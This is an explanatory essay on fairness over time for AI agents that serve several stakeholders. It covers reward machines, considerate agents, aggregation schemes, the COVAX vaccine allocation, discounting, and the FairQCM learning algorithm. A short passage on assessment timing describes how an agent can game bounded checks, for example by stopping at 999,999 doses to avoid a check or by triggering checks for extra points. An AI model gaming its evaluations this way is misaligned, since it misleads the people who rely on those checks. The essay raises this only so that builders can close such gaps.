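The diner who wants dessert first needs the same machine with the two events swapped. If the table shares one order of courses, the assistant can alternate between the two orders from meal to meal, and each diner's status is the total reward their machine has given. The assistant has to keep that total separately, because a reward machine has a finite number of stages and can't count without limit. Toro Icarte and colleagues give counting visits to a state as an example of something a reward machine cannot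 express.

### Looking ahead instead of back

The Toronto group has also worked on an agent that considers what it leaves behind for others. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2024), in *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI*, give the example of a robot chef in a shared student kitchen, which should clean up and not finish the milk. The agent's reward is

- α₁ r₁(s, a, s′) while its task continues, and
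- α₁ r₁(s, a, s′) + γ α₂ F(𝒱, P, s′) when the action ends the task.

Here r₁ is the agent's own reward. 𝒱 is a set of value functions, each of which gives the future return someone might expect from the final state s′, and P is the probability of each function. The "caring coefficients" α₁ and α₂ weight the agent's own reward and other people's prospects, respectively.

F has three versions. *Be Considerate*, an earlier paper by Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), illustrates them with simulated agents that take turns playing with a doll and have to walk to wherever the last one left it.

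| Version | F | Where the considerate agent leaves the doll |
|---|---|---|
| Expected future return | Σ P(V) · V(s′) | Closer to most of the others |
| Worst case | Lowest V(s′) | Where the farthest agent has the shortest walk |
| Penalty for harm | Σ P(V) · min(V(s′), V(s₀)) | Where it was |

In the last version, s₀ is the initial state. Making someone worse off than they were at the start lowers the reward, but making them better off doesn't raise it. Moving the doll would make one of the others worse off, so the agent leaves it alone.

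Another variant replaces F with the probability that the next person can start what they want to do. This measures their ability to act instead of their wellbeing. In the kitchen, the probability would depend partly on whether the next student finds a clean pan.

In a larger test, two agents each had to build a box and needed the same key. Both acted at the same time, and the caring agent's reward included α₂ times the other agent's reward.

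| α₂ | Caring agent's reward | Other agent's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/90 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Between 1/90 and 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

The caring agent loses 1 by returning the key and spares the other agent a loss of 90, so a tiny coefficient is enough to make it do so. When the coefficient is above 1, the caring agent also lets the other go first, losing 8 while the other gains 8.

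An agent that cares about one person can leave another worse off. In a third simulation, Alice loses 20 points if anyone crosses her garden, and the agent loses 50 if it builds a fence. With a coefficient of 0 for Alice, the agent walks through the garden, and with 1 it goes round. With 10 it builds the fence, so Bob has to take the longer path too.

F depends only on the state at the end, so it gives the booking assistant no reason to make up for the third friend's losses. The status function doesn't account for the state the agent leaves behind, so an agent could equalize everyone's counts and still leave the kitchen unusable. An agent whose actions have lasting effects needs both kinds of measure. The forward-looking one is harder to check because it relies on predictions, and it can give an agent a reason to delay finishing its task, because the penalty for leaving others badly off applies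 only at the end.

### Comparing different people's rewards

Different people's rewards have no common unit. As Alamdari and colleagues explain in *Policy Aggregation*, a person's best course of action stays the same however their rewards are scaled, so we can't tell from their behaviour whether one friend gets twice as much out of a good dinner as another. They consider this a shortcoming of earlier fairness methods, including the Toronto group's own.

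A common remedy is to rescale each person's return:

(return − lowest possible) / (highest possible − lowest possible)

After rescaling, a friend who rates the two types of restaurant 50 and 100 and one who rates them 0 and 1 both have ratings of 0 and 1. This doesn't affect voting rules that use only rankings. But it causes problems if the agent compares or adds the rescaled numbers, because someone who finds Y slightly dull and someone who can't stand it both get 0 for a dinner there. Rescaling treats everyone's best and worst outcomes as equally important, which may be a good rule for a group of friends but is a poor one when some people have far more at stake.

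### Unequal stakes and costs

Counts avoid the problem of units by treating every decision alike, even though some matter more than others. If a workplace agent lets one team choose the times of ten meetings and another team set ten budgets, both have a count of 10. An agent that has to equalise counts also has an incentive to give a minority its wins on minor matters, where the majority loses least. The group can reduce this problem by agreeing how to weight each kind of decision before anyone knows who will win which decisions.

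The companies that run language models have a similar difficulty with requests of different lengths. Sheng, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness in Serving Large Language Models*, compare a client whose requests take 2,000 tokens each with one whose requests take 200. If a server has 44,000 tokens to give out, the two rules work out as follows:

| What the server equalises | Requests served, long and short | Tokens used, long and short |
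|---|---|---|
| Requests | 20 and 20 | 40,000 and 4,000 |
| Tokens | 11 and 110 | 22,000 and 22,000 |

Sheng and colleagues consider equal numbers of requests unfair to the second client, so they measure tokens instead. In their tests, an output token counts twice as much as an input token because it costs more to produce.

That is sensible for paying customers, but harsher on people who can't help needing more resources, such as an employee who needs every document translated. If the agent measures treatment by resources and equalises those, this employee gets less done than others. If it measures and equalises results, the employee uses a large part of the shared budget. The agent can record both resources and results, but the organisation has to decide which extra needs it is willing to cover.

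### People who join, leave or miss a round

The status function returns a list of fixed length, so the definition doesn't cover a group whose membership changes. Suppose three children have 8 doughnuts each when a fourth joins with none. If the agent always gives the next doughnut to whoever has the fewest, the fourth child gets the next 8.

| Newcomer's starting status | Who gets the next eight doughnuts |
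|---|---|
| 0 | The newcomer gets all eight |
| 8, the group's average | Each child gets two |

Starting a newcomer at zero treats them as someone the agent has neglected. This is right when the total matters, since a country that joins a vaccine scheme late does have fewer vaccines. When the aim is a fair share from now on, the average is the better starting point. It also protects existing members who are behind. If the three children have 6, 8 and 10, a newcomer who starts at 8 has to wait until the child with 6 has caught up.

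Sheng and colleagues built this into their scheduler, which serves the client with the lowest counter first. When a client arrives, or returns after a quiet period, the scheduler raises its counter to at least the lowest one among the clients already waiting. It never lowers a counter, so a client that has had more than its share can't erase that record by leaving for a while. Their fairness guarantee for busy clients also holds if the scheduler raises the counter to any level up to the highest one, including the average.

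They also tested a scheduler that didn't raise counters. One client sent few requests for five minutes, and then it and another client both sent more than their share. The first client got much more service in the second period because it still had credit from the first. When the scheduler did raise counters, the two clients got the same amount. On traffic from a real service with 27 clients, raising counters reduced the average inequality in service from 324 to 252 on the researchers' measure, with no loss of speed.

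Absences create the same kind of credit when a voting system treats absent voters as approving nothing, because they then look dissatisfied in every round they miss. Shah and colleagues point out that some voting rules that take past rounds into account then give these voters too much power when they return. The researchers ran simulations that filled in each absent person's votes using a model of that person's past choices, and fairness stayed roughly stable until people missed more than half the rounds.

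A missed round should count if the decision still affects the person who was absent. A friend who is ill at home gets nothing from a dinner at Y, so the assistant could divide each friend's count by the number of dinners they attended. The budget still affects a committee member who missed the vote, so the agent should record that decision as a win or a loss for them.

Departures can make an agent's record look better than it is. If three friends have statuses of 8, 8 and 4 and the third quits in frustration, the remaining two have equal statuses. The record should therefore keep the final status of everyone who leaves. If the assistant knows that someone is moving away, it should make up what it owes them before they go.

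## Combining results across people and time

Once every stakeholder has a status, a builder must choose a rule for combining the statuses into a single score. The builder must also decide how often to measure them, because a year that ends well may have gone badly for someone along the way. Either choice can change which of two years scores higher.

Klassen and colleagues express these choices as two functions, W_ex and B. Together with the status function U, these functions make up a *temporal pluralism scheme*, ⟨U, W_ex, B⟩.

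- The *filter function*, B : (S × A)* × S → {0, 1}, marks the times at which statuses count. B(τ) is 1 if the score should include the statuses at the end of the trajectory τ, and 0 otherwise.
- The *extended aggregation function*, W_ex : (ℝⁿ)* → ℝ, takes the lists of statuses from all the marked times and turns them into one number. Higher is better.

If B marks the times t₁, t₂, …, tₖ, the trajectory's *temporal pluralism score* is W_ex(u₁, u₂, …, uₖ), where uⱼ is the list of statuses at time tⱼ.

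In their restaurant example, U counts each friend's dinners at their preferred type, B marks every tenth dinner, and W_ex multiplies all the counts from all the marked dinners. A shorter version with six dinners, and checks after the third and sixth, shows how this works:

| Dinners | Counts after three (X, X, Y) | Counts after six | Score with both checks | Score with only the last check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
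| XXYXXY | 2, 2, 1 | 4, 4, 2 | 4 × 32 = **128** | **32** |
| XYXYXY | 2, 2, 1 | 3, 3, 3 | 4 × 27 = 108 | 27 |
| XXXXYY | 3, 3, 0 | 4, 4, 2 | 0 × 32 = 0 | **32** |

The first and third sequences contain the same dinners in a different order, so they tie if we check only at the end. They differ if we check after the third dinner, because in one of them the friend who likes Y has not yet had a dinner they like.

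A score of 0 is crude because it ranks XXXXYY equal to six dinners at X. In one of their simulations, Alamdari and colleagues avoided zeros by adding 1 to each count before multiplying. Doing the same here gives scores of 1,350, 1,152 and 1,200, so XXXXYY now beats the even split. A seemingly technical fix can therefore change the ranking. Before adopting a scheme, a builder should try it on a few short sequences that the stakeholders can rank for themselves.

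### Choosing when to check

The Toronto group distinguishes four kinds of assessment:

| Assessment | Times that count | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term | Only the end | Doses delivered by the end of a programme |
| Periodic | Every p steps | Every tenth dinner |
| Anytime | Every step | Every dinner |
| Bounded | Whenever a chosen condition holds | After each million vaccines |

A long-term check is enough when waiting does no harm. Periodic checks suit work that comes in rounds. In an example from Klassen and colleagues, a robot delivering goods to a group of people seems to ignore some of them until it finishes the round. Similarly, if a chatbot that recommends universities leaves a suitable one off a single list, it means little, but Bachmann and colleagues count repeated omissions of that university as a violation of temporal fairness.

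Anytime assessment can set a standard that no agent can meet. After the first dinner, at least one friend has a count of zero, so a score that multiplies the counts from every dinner is zero for every possible sequence and gives the assistant no guidance. Adding up the products after each dinner works better, with totals of 61 for XXYXXY, 58 for XYXYXY and 48 for XXXXYY. *Algorithmic Challenges in Ensuring Fairness at the Time of Decision* (2021) instead proposes a weaker standard, between testing each period separately and requiring every decision to be fair in relation to those at all other times, so that decisions have some room to change.

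Less frequent checks leave gaps that an agent can exploit. If the only check comes after twelve dinners, the assistant can schedule all the dinners at Y last without lowering its score. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because an agent that maximises the score has no reason to prefer one order to the other and may settle on whichever is easier.

Another weakness of bounded assessment is that the agent's own actions can determine when a check takes place. Suppose a check follows every million doses and subtracts points for the gap between countries. An agent can avoid the first check by stopping at 999,999 doses. If each check adds points instead, the agent gains by triggering as many as it can. Scheduling checks by date removes both incentives, and choosing dates the agent can't predict makes it risky to leave anyone behind for long.

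### Three orders of combination

The two vaccine plans, one serving country A before B and the other serving both equally every month, show what W_ex has to decide. Let each country's status be its total so far, in thousands of doses:

| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First plan: totals for A and B | 20, 0 | 40, 0 | 40, 20 | 40, 40 | |
| Product | 0 | 0 | 800 | 1,600 | **2,400** |
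| Second plan: totals for A and B | 10, 10 | 20, 20 | 30, 30 | 40, 40 | |
| Product | 100 | 400 | 900 | 1,600 | **3,000** |

Both plans score 1,600 on a long-term check. The second plan scores higher if we either add up the monthly products or look at the worst-off country in the worst month, which has 0 under the first plan and 10 under the second.

Both of these methods combine *people first*: they reduce each month to one number and then combine the months. Alamdari and colleagues call this "timepoint-first" and write it as

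W_ex(u₁, …, uₖ) = W_temporal(W(u₁), …, W(uₖ))

where W combines the stakeholders at one time and W_temporal combines the times. It could add, average or discount the monthly results, or keep only the lowest.

A builder can also combine *times first*, adding up each country's statuses over the four months and then comparing the countries. The remaining option is to treat every person at every time as a *separate individual*, as the restaurant scheme does, and put all the numbers into one welfare function.

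A third plan shows how the orders can give different results. Its monthly shipments of 20,000 go to A, B, B and A. Country A's running totals, in thousands, are 20, 20, 20 and 40, and B's are 0, 20, 40 and 40.

| Shipments | People first: sum of monthly products | Times first: product of the countries' sums | All separate: product of all eight numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A, B, B | 2,400 | 140 × 60 = 8,400 | 0 |
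| A, B, B, A | 2,800 | 100 × 100 = 10,000 | 0 |
| Split every month | 3,000 | 100 × 100 = 10,000 | 57.6 billion |

If the countries' results are combined only at the end, the plan A, B, B, A is as good as an even split, because B's lead in the third month cancels out A's lead in the first. Under the other two orders, B's wait still counts against the plan.

The order matters only when the builder uses different operations for people and for times. If both steps multiply, or both take the minimum, all three orders give the same result. The restaurant scheme multiplies everything, so the order doesn't affect its result.

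Alamdari and colleagues point out that combining people first reduces each month to a single number, which makes it hard to recover who was behind. The score therefore can't easily let one month's unfairness balance another's. Their alternative starts with each stakeholder's overall unfairness, which is the sum of how far above or below the average that stakeholder was each month. W_ex is the negative of the sum of the squares of these totals. The first plan scores −3,200, while A, B, B, A and the even split both score 0.

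### Whole lives or parts of lives

Philosophers have debated whether, in human lives, one person's later lead should cancel another's earlier one. Many egalitarians have held that equality applies to whole lives. Thomas Nagel took this view in *Equality and Partiality* (1991), and Norman Daniels applied a version of it to age groups in *Am I My Parents' Keeper?* (1988). Daniels argued that a society can treat the young and the old differently without treating anyone unequally, since everyone who lives long enough passes through both stages. On his account, society should spread resources over a life as a prudent person would.

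Dennis McKerlie challenged the whole-life view in *Equality and Time* (1989). He imagined a feudal society in which nobles and peasants exchange roles every ten years. Everyone fares equally well over a lifetime, so the society is equal on the whole-life view. But at every moment the nobles live far better than the peasants, and McKerlie thought egalitarians should object to this.

To put numbers on the example, let a decade as a noble be worth 9 and a decade as a peasant 1. In a second society, everyone gets 4 in each decade. Over two decades, the three orders give:

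| Society | Times first | People first | All separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobles and peasants swap | 10 × 10 = **100** | 9 + 9 = 18 | 81 |
| Everyone gets 4 | 8 × 8 = 64 | 16 + 16 = **32** | **256** |

Combining times first amounts to a whole-life view, which ranks the feudal society higher because its lifetime totals are higher. The second society ranks higher under the other two orders.

McKerlie's critics reply that comparing people at each moment rules out compensation. Suppose one person had 9 in the first decade and the other had 1. In the second decade, they could swap or each have 5. Anyone who thinks the person who had 1 deserves to catch up will want the swap. Times first scores the swap higher, at 100 against 84. People first scores equal shares higher, at 34 against 18, and so does treating all the decades separately, at 225 against 81. In his later work, McKerlie kept whole-life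 equality as one concern and added a special concern for people who are badly off at a particular time.

The objection is serious for a shared agent, since balancing over time is meant to make up for past losses. But it applies only when the status covers a single period. If the status is a running total, the two people end with 10 each under the swap, and with 14 and 6 under equal shares. Adding up the products of their totals at the end of each decade gives 109 for the swap and 93 for equal shares, so even a score that combines results across people before time rewards compensation. A builder therefore has to choose U and W_ex together.

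A score based on running totals can stay fairly high even when one person is neglected for a whole period. On the poster, Klassen and colleagues check after every twelve dinners and say they want variety within each dozen. Suppose the first dozen gives the friends 8, 8 and 4, and the assistant then books X twelve times. The totals become 20, 20 and 4, with a product of 1,600. A second dozen like the first would have given 16, 16 and 8, with a product of 2,048. The score is only 22 percent lower, even though the friend who likes Y has gone a whole dozen without a good dinner. If the counts restarted at each check, the second dozen would score zero, but the assistant could not make up for an earlier dozen. A builder who wants both protections can include both kinds of count.

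The whole-life view also requires a person whose life can be considered as a whole, so it suits a friend who stays in the group better than it suits a country.

### The COVAX case

COVAX tried to keep vaccine coverage equal across countries throughout its programme as well as at the end. WHO's *Allocation Mechanism for COVAX Facility Vaccines* (2020) set out two phases. In the first, countries would receive doses in proportion to their populations, with coverage rising at the same pace everywhere where possible, until each had enough for 20 percent of its people, or for a smaller share if it had requested less. In the second, if supplies were very short, countries at greater risk would receive doses faster, though WHO expected the others to wait weeks longer, not months. The mechanism also allowed exceptions because a shipment for a small percentage of a small country might be impractical,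 and coverage can't stay exactly equal at every moment when doses arrive in batches.

In the Toronto group's terms, COVAX's first phase used vaccine coverage as the status and checked it at each round of allocation. Gavi, the vaccine alliance that helped run COVAX, said the fifth round left out countries that had already reached 20 percent coverage through earlier allocations, including donations.

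But COVAX's early records covered only its own doses. *COVAX assigned early Pfizer shots to vaccination leaders UK, UAE* (Francesco Guarascio, Reuters, September 2021) reported that in March COVAX had allotted Britain more than half a million Pfizer doses and Botswana 20,000. Almost half of Britain's people had already had a shot, while Botswana had not begun vaccinating. Both allotments came to roughly 8 doses per thousand people, so COVAX had treated the countries equally by its own measure, which ignored the vaccines Britain had bought directly from manufacturers. Gavi pointed out that Britain was one of the few countries with the freezers the Pfizer vaccine needed. According to the version of the report in Dawn, COVAX was by then planning to count vaccinations from every source.

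In late June 2021, COVAX sent Britain about 530,000 vaccine doses, more than double what it sent to the whole of Africa that month, according to WHYY's *Rich nations dip into COVAX supply while poor wait for shots* (2021).

COVAX's larger problem was supply. It aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021 but delivered fewer than 1 billion, according to *The COVID-19 pandemic and access to vaccines in Latin America*. It did not reach 1.997 billion until its close in 2023. When the Bureau of Investigative Journalism put criticisms to COVAX for *How Covax failed on its promise to vaccinate the world* (2021), COVAX called the volumes available to it "unacceptable" and urged manufacturers and governments to give it priority.

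Yoo, Mehta and colleagues (2022), in *COVAX and equitable access to COVID-19 vaccines*, examined deliveries to 148 countries and territories up to January 2022. Countries had not progressed at the same rate:

| Country | COVAX doses delivered per 100 people |
|---|---|
| Rwanda | 110 |
| Bangladesh | 81 |
| Nigeria | 29 |
| Chad | 8 |
| Democratic Republic of the Congo | 6 |

Part of the reason was that some countries lacked the cold storage, warehouses and staff to receive the doses COVAX had allocated to them. Overall, the benefits per person were very slightly higher in poorer countries. But COVAX supplied only about a fifth of the world's doses. In early 2022, high-income countries had vaccinated more than 80 percent of their people, while low-income countries had vaccinated less than 10 percent. An allocator with such a small share of the supply can reduce a gap like that but can't close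 it.

Some scholars whom Yoo and colleagues cite object to the aim itself, because giving every country enough for the same 20 percent ignores which countries have large outbreaks or more vulnerable people. On this view, COVAX would have been unfair even with perfect records and plenty of vaccine, because equal progress was the wrong thing to measure.

### Chances and outcomes

An agent usually can't know in advance which trajectory its policy will produce. Alamdari and colleagues therefore score a policy by the average score of its possible trajectories, weighted by probability. Because they score each trajectory before averaging, a policy gets credit for fair outcomes but not for giving stakeholders fair chances.

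Suppose the assistant tosses one coin before the first of six dinners. Heads means X every time, and tails means Y every time. Each friend can expect three good dinners, but whichever way the coin lands, someone gets none. Compare this with tossing a coin before each dinner, and with alternating between X and Y:

| Policy | Expected good dinners (X, X, Y) | Product of the expected counts | Expected product of the actual counts |
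|---|---|---|---|
| One coin toss for everything | 3, 3, 3 | 27 | 0 |
| A coin toss before each dinner | 3, 3, 3 | 27 | 22.5 |
| Alternating X and Y | 3, 3, 3 | 27 | 27 |

The product of the expected counts is the same for all three policies. The expected product differs between them and ranks them in the order most people would probably choose. Voting on policies by their expected returns, as in *Policy Aggregation*, also fails to distinguish them.

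Judging outcomes alone also has a weakness when there is only one decision to make. The product of the friends' counts is zero after any single dinner, so tossing a coin scores no better than giving the majority its way. The economist Peter Diamond raised a similar objection in 1967 to judging a society by the expected sum of its members' utilities. He argued that when two people have equal claims to something only one can have, a fair lottery seems better than giving it to one of them outright. An agent that faces large, unrepeatable decisions may need a separate rule about chances, such as drawing lots whenever the outcomes score equally.

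### Stakeholders who discount the future differently

The need for memory doesn't depend on caring about equality. It can arise even when an agent only adds up what its stakeholders want, if some of them are more patient than others. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, shows this with an agent that chooses each day between work and play. The two aims could belong to one person or to two stakeholders. Play gives a reward of 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, so it matters mostly today. Work gives 0.3 with a factor of 0.9, so tomorrow's work counts almost as much as today's. Adding the two discounted totals gives:

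| Plan | Value on the first day |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | **3.20** |
| Play twice, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow. But an agent without memory faces the same choice tomorrow, makes the same calculation and plays again. It postpones work forever and ends up with the worst plan in the table.

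To keep to the plan, the agent has to evaluate tomorrow's choice the way it does today. By tomorrow, the weight on work has shrunk to 0.9 of its original size and the weight on play to 0.5, so work counts for 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 times as much relative to play. With these weights, working from the second day on is worth 1.8 × 3 = 5.40 and playing once more first is worth 0.5 + 1.8 × 2.7 = 5.36, so the agent works. The relative weight on work grows by a factor of 1.8 each day, reaching 3.24 after two days and about 357 after ten.

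Pitis proved that this is a general problem. Consider these requirements:

- The agent's combined preferences obey the standard axioms of rational choice under uncertainty.
- It still agrees tomorrow with the plan it made today.
- If every stakeholder is indifferent between two prospects, so is the agent.
- The method works for any set of stakeholder preferences, and each stakeholder's preferences can affect the result.

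By a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, an agent that meets the first and third requirements must use a weighted sum of the stakeholders' values. If the weights are fixed, its discount factor must also equal each stakeholder's to meet the second. It can't equal both 0.9 and 0.5, so no fixed, memoryless reward represents both stakeholders consistently. Letting the weights depend on history solves this. The agent only has to add one number per stakeholder to the state and update it at every step.

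The scores in the Toronto group's restaurant example don't satisfy these requirements. Friends who care only about their expected number of good dinners are indifferent between the three coin-toss and alternation policies above, but the expected product ranks them. A builder who wants to reward fair outcomes has to give up the third requirement. Pitis's result gives builders who would rather keep that requirement a reason to use memory.

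Consistency may also be unfair. As the weights drift, the impatient stakeholder soon has almost no influence, and the agent keeps following the plan that looked best on the first day. Pitis considers this a strong argument against using consistency to decide what an agent should do in the long run, since people's preferences change and one generation should not have to follow its ancestors' wishes. The proposed compromise, *historical discounting*, pulls the weights back towards the stakeholders' current starting weights at each step. A parameter η sets how much the past counts, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (full consistency).

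In one example, preferences shift over the first ten steps towards playing once every ten steps:

| η | What the agent does | Value to the first day's decision maker |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Plays for 5 steps, then every 10 steps | 2.635 |
| 0.9 | Plays once, works for 14 steps, then plays every 10 steps | 3.105 |
| 1 | Plays once, then works forever | 3.200 |

When η is 0.9, the first decision maker gives up about 3 percent of the best achievable value, and later ones eventually get what they want. Pitis leaves open how to compare the value of states reached at different times and warns against adopting an answer just because it seems to work.

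### Weighing fairness against quality

The restaurant scheme scores only how the stakeholders fare. In many settings, someone also cares how well the agent does its job. *Temporal Fairness in Decision Making Problems*, by Manuel Torres and colleagues at J.P. Morgan AI Research, puts both into one formula. At each step, the agent chooses the decision x that maximises

Q(x) + βF_H(x)

where Q is the quality of the decision, F_H is the fairness of the whole history H with x added to it, and β sets how much fairness counts.

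Their running example is a university department that assigns courses to lecturers. Over four semesters, one lecturer has taught 8.5 courses and another 3.5. The department now has three more to assign. Fairness is 1 minus the gap between the lecturers' loads, divided by the total number of courses:

| New courses (first, second lecturer) | Fairness of this semester alone | Fairness including the past |
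|---|---|---|
| 1.5, 1.5 | **1.00** | 0.67 |
| 1, 2 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| 0, 3 | 0.00 | **0.87** |

If the department splits the courses evenly from now on, the gap stays at five courses. The score still rises to 0.9 after ten semesters because the gap becomes a smaller share of a growing total. If we ignore quality, the method that counts history closes the gap in two semesters and then splits the courses evenly.

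Fairness usually reduces quality somewhat. In a test with three lecturers of different skill, always choosing the best ones gave a teaching quality of 1. Over ten semesters, average quality fell to 0.70 with β at 0.125 and to 0.59 with β at 2. The department tended to favour the skilled lecturers until the imbalance built up, then compensate the others.

An agent can lose a lot of efficiency when it tries to repair a large imbalance quickly. Torres and colleagues also planned routes for four delivery vehicles, two of which had already travelled much farther than the others. The shortest set of routes totalled 74 units of distance. Making the new routes equal raised the total to 112, and taking history into account raised it to about 151, because the two vehicles that had travelled less did nearly all the driving. A lower β, or a limit on how much of the imbalance to correct at once, would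 spread the extra distance over more rounds.

A decision that looks best now may also be wrong if circumstances are about to change. Suppose the department knows the first lecturer can't teach next semester. Giving all three courses to the second lecturer both now and next semester leaves the second lecturer with more courses than the first, for a fairness score of 0.94. Giving the first lecturer half a course now leaves both with nine courses after next semester, for a score of 1. Torres and colleagues therefore extend the formula to cover a sequence of future decisions, discounting each by how far ahead it is. This works when the agent has a good forecast.

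## Training an agent that takes its past decisions into account

Once a builder has chosen a score for trajectories, the agent needs a policy that scores well. Sometimes a person can write one by hand, such as a rule that always serves whoever has received the least. When actions have uncertain or delayed effects, the agent usually has to learn its policy by trial and error. It then needs a record of the past, and the form of that record affects how well it learns.

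### Why the present state is not enough

A rule can be fair in every round and still leave one person far behind. In an example from *Credit Fairness* (2026), three users each put one unit of a resource into a shared pool every round. Anyone who needs their own unit keeps it, and the rule divides spare units equally among those who want more.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
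| Users 1 and 2 each want | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Users 1 and 2 each get | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 4 |
| User 3 wants | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| User 3 gets | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

User 3 lent a unit twice and got nothing back, because the rule doesn't account for past loans. If user 3 could reclaim those two units in round 3, everyone would end up with three units. *Credit Fairness* therefore proposes giving users priority over resources they have lent.

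Training can't make up for a missing record either. Suppose the booking assistant has six dinners to arrange and its score is the product of the three friends' final counts. An agent without memory can only learn a fixed probability of booking Y for each dinner. The best probability is 0.37, which gives an average score of 24.6. An agent that remembers how often it has booked Y can stop after two bookings and score 32 every time.

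Memory augmentation gives the agent such a record. As Alamdari and colleagues define it, it has three parts: a finite set M of memory states, a starting memory, and an update rule μ. After each step, the new memory is

mₜ₊₁ = μ(mₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

where mₜ is the old memory, aₜ the action and sₜ₊₁ the state that followed. The agent then treats the pair (s, m) as its current state. For the six dinners, the memory can be a number from 0 to 6 that starts at 0 and goes up by one after each dinner at Y. The environment behaves exactly as before, but two Fridays with different histories now look different to the agent.

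An agent with a deadline may need to track how much time is left as well as how everyone has been treated, because the best action can depend on both.

### Which records fit in a finite memory

Alamdari and colleagues proved two theorems that together settle when a finite memory can supply the status function. It can do so exactly when the function meets both of these conditions:

- The function takes only finitely many values.
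- For each value, the histories that lead to it form a *regular* set. This means that a machine with a fixed number of stages, reading the history one step at a time, can tell whether a history belongs to the set.

The proof that these conditions are sufficient builds one such machine for each value. The memory stores the current stage of every machine. At any moment exactly one machine matches, and its value is the status. Conversely, if a finite memory already supplies the status, the state and the memory together form a machine of the required kind.

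| What the status records | Finitely many values? | Is a finite memory enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Whose turn it is | Yes | Yes |
| Good dinners among the last twelve | Yes, 0 to 12 | Yes, by storing the last twelve |
| All good dinners so far | No | No |
| Whether X and Y have had equally many dinners | Yes, only two | No, because the gap can grow without limit |

The last row shows why the second condition is necessary. The answer is always yes or no, but to work it out the agent has to track a gap that can be any size.

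Running totals are the most natural status, but they fail the test because they can grow without limit. That may not matter in practice, since no agent runs forever. A count over twelve dinners has only 13 possible values, and Alamdari and colleagues note that an agent can store each stakeholder's return if the run is short enough.

Storing the totals is easier than learning from them. If an agent hands out up to 100 doughnuts to five people, there are about 97 million possible combinations of totals. A learner that treats each combination as a separate situation will never encounter most of them.

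### Learning from records the agent didn't have

Alamdari and colleagues designed an algorithm called FairQCM (Fair Q-Learning with Counterfactual Memories) to learn more from each experience. It builds on Q-learning, a standard method in which the agent keeps an estimate Q(x, a), for every situation x and action a, of the discounted total reward it can expect if it takes action a in situation x and acts as well as possible afterwards. In FairQCM, a situation is a state together with a memory.

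When action a leads from x to x′ and earns the reward r, the agent moves its old estimate part of the way towards what it has just observed:

Q(x, a) ← (1 − α) Q(x, a) + α [r + γ max Q(x′, a′)]

The maximum is over the next actions a′, and the learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves. FairQCM repeats five steps:

1. The agent reads the current state and memory, and picks some other memories it could have had.
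2. It takes an action and observes the next state.
3. It updates its real memory and calculates the reward, which is the group's score after that step.
4. For each alternative memory, it applies the same update rule and calculates the reward it would have received.
5. It updates its estimates using the real experience and all the imagined ones.

Suppose three customers have had 3, 1 and 2 doughnuts, and the agent gives the next one to the second customer. The reward is the sum of the natural logarithms of each count plus one. One real step then gives the agent several lessons:

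| Experience | Counts before | Counts after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 3, 1, 2 | 3, 2, 2 | 3.58 |
| Imagined | 4, 2, 3 | 4, 3, 3 | 4.38 |
| Imagined | 5, 2, 4 | 5, 3, 4 | 4.79 |

The agent needs only the update rule and the scoring formula, both of which its builder wrote. It doesn't need to know how likely each customer is to come to the counter. The method works because the record doesn't affect how customers come and go. If neglected customers stopped coming, the imagined experiences would be wrong unless the state showed who had given up. The idea comes from a similar algorithm for reward machines by Toro Icarte and colleagues.

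### What the convergence proof covers

FairQCM's estimates converge to the correct values with probability 1, and so yield the best policy, under these conditions:

- The discount factor is below 1.
- For every situation and action, the learning rates are below 1 and add up to infinity, while their squares have a finite sum. The rates 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on qualify. The agent must therefore keep learning about every action in every situation, though imagined experiences count.
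- The agent picks the alternative memories before it sees the outcome of its action. If it imagined extra experiences only after winning a lottery, it would overestimate the chance of winning.
- The scheme is *reward-like*. It first combines everyone's statuses at each step into one number that depends only on the current state and memory, and then adds up the discounted numbers.

The proof applies only to a table of estimates, so it doesn't cover the neural networks that Alamdari and colleagues used in their main experiments. Even their small test with a table used a fixed learning rate of 0.1, which breaks the second condition because the squares of a fixed rate add up to infinity.

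With periodic checks, the agent's memory must also include a counter for its position in the cycle. The agent gets a reward only at the checks, and standard algorithms for runs of fixed length can then find a policy.

Some of the scoring schemes in the previous section are not reward-like. The restaurant scheme of Klassen and colleagues, for example, multiplies the results of different checks instead of adding them. Others score a trajectory by its worst moment, or let one month's unfairness cancel another's. A builder can often still train an agent on such a scheme by storing the score so far and rewarding the agent for each change in it. Without discounting, these rewards add up to the final score minus the starting one. This method takes extra memory, and it works only if the agent can update the score without the full history.

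### The doughnut shop and the bank

Alamdari and colleagues tested FairQCM in two simulations. In the first, a shop bakes one doughnut per step for 100 steps. Each of five customers is at the counter with probability 0.8, and the agent chooses who gets the doughnut. If it picks someone who isn't there, the doughnut goes to waste and the reward is zero.

They compared several kinds of memory. To see how these differ, suppose three customers A, B and C receive doughnuts in the order A, B, C, A, A, B, C:

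| Memory | What it stores | Contents at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Full record | Every count | 3, 2, 2 |
| Differences only | Each count minus the lowest | 1, 0, 0 |
| Reset when equal | Counts since everyone was last equal | 2, 1, 1 |
| Recurrent network | Whatever the network learns to retain | No explicit record |

Storing only the differences makes the agent's task simpler, since it can treat (3, 2, 2) and (10, 9, 9) as the same situation. But those two situations earn different rewards in the doughnut shop, and the agent can't tell them apart from the differences alone.

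FairQCM used the full record and up to 32 imagined experiences per step. Over ten runs, it reached a higher total Nash welfare than any other learning method. It also came first in a smaller version with three customers and twelve steps. The recurrent network did better than some of the agents with explicit records, and it learned more quickly not to waste doughnuts.

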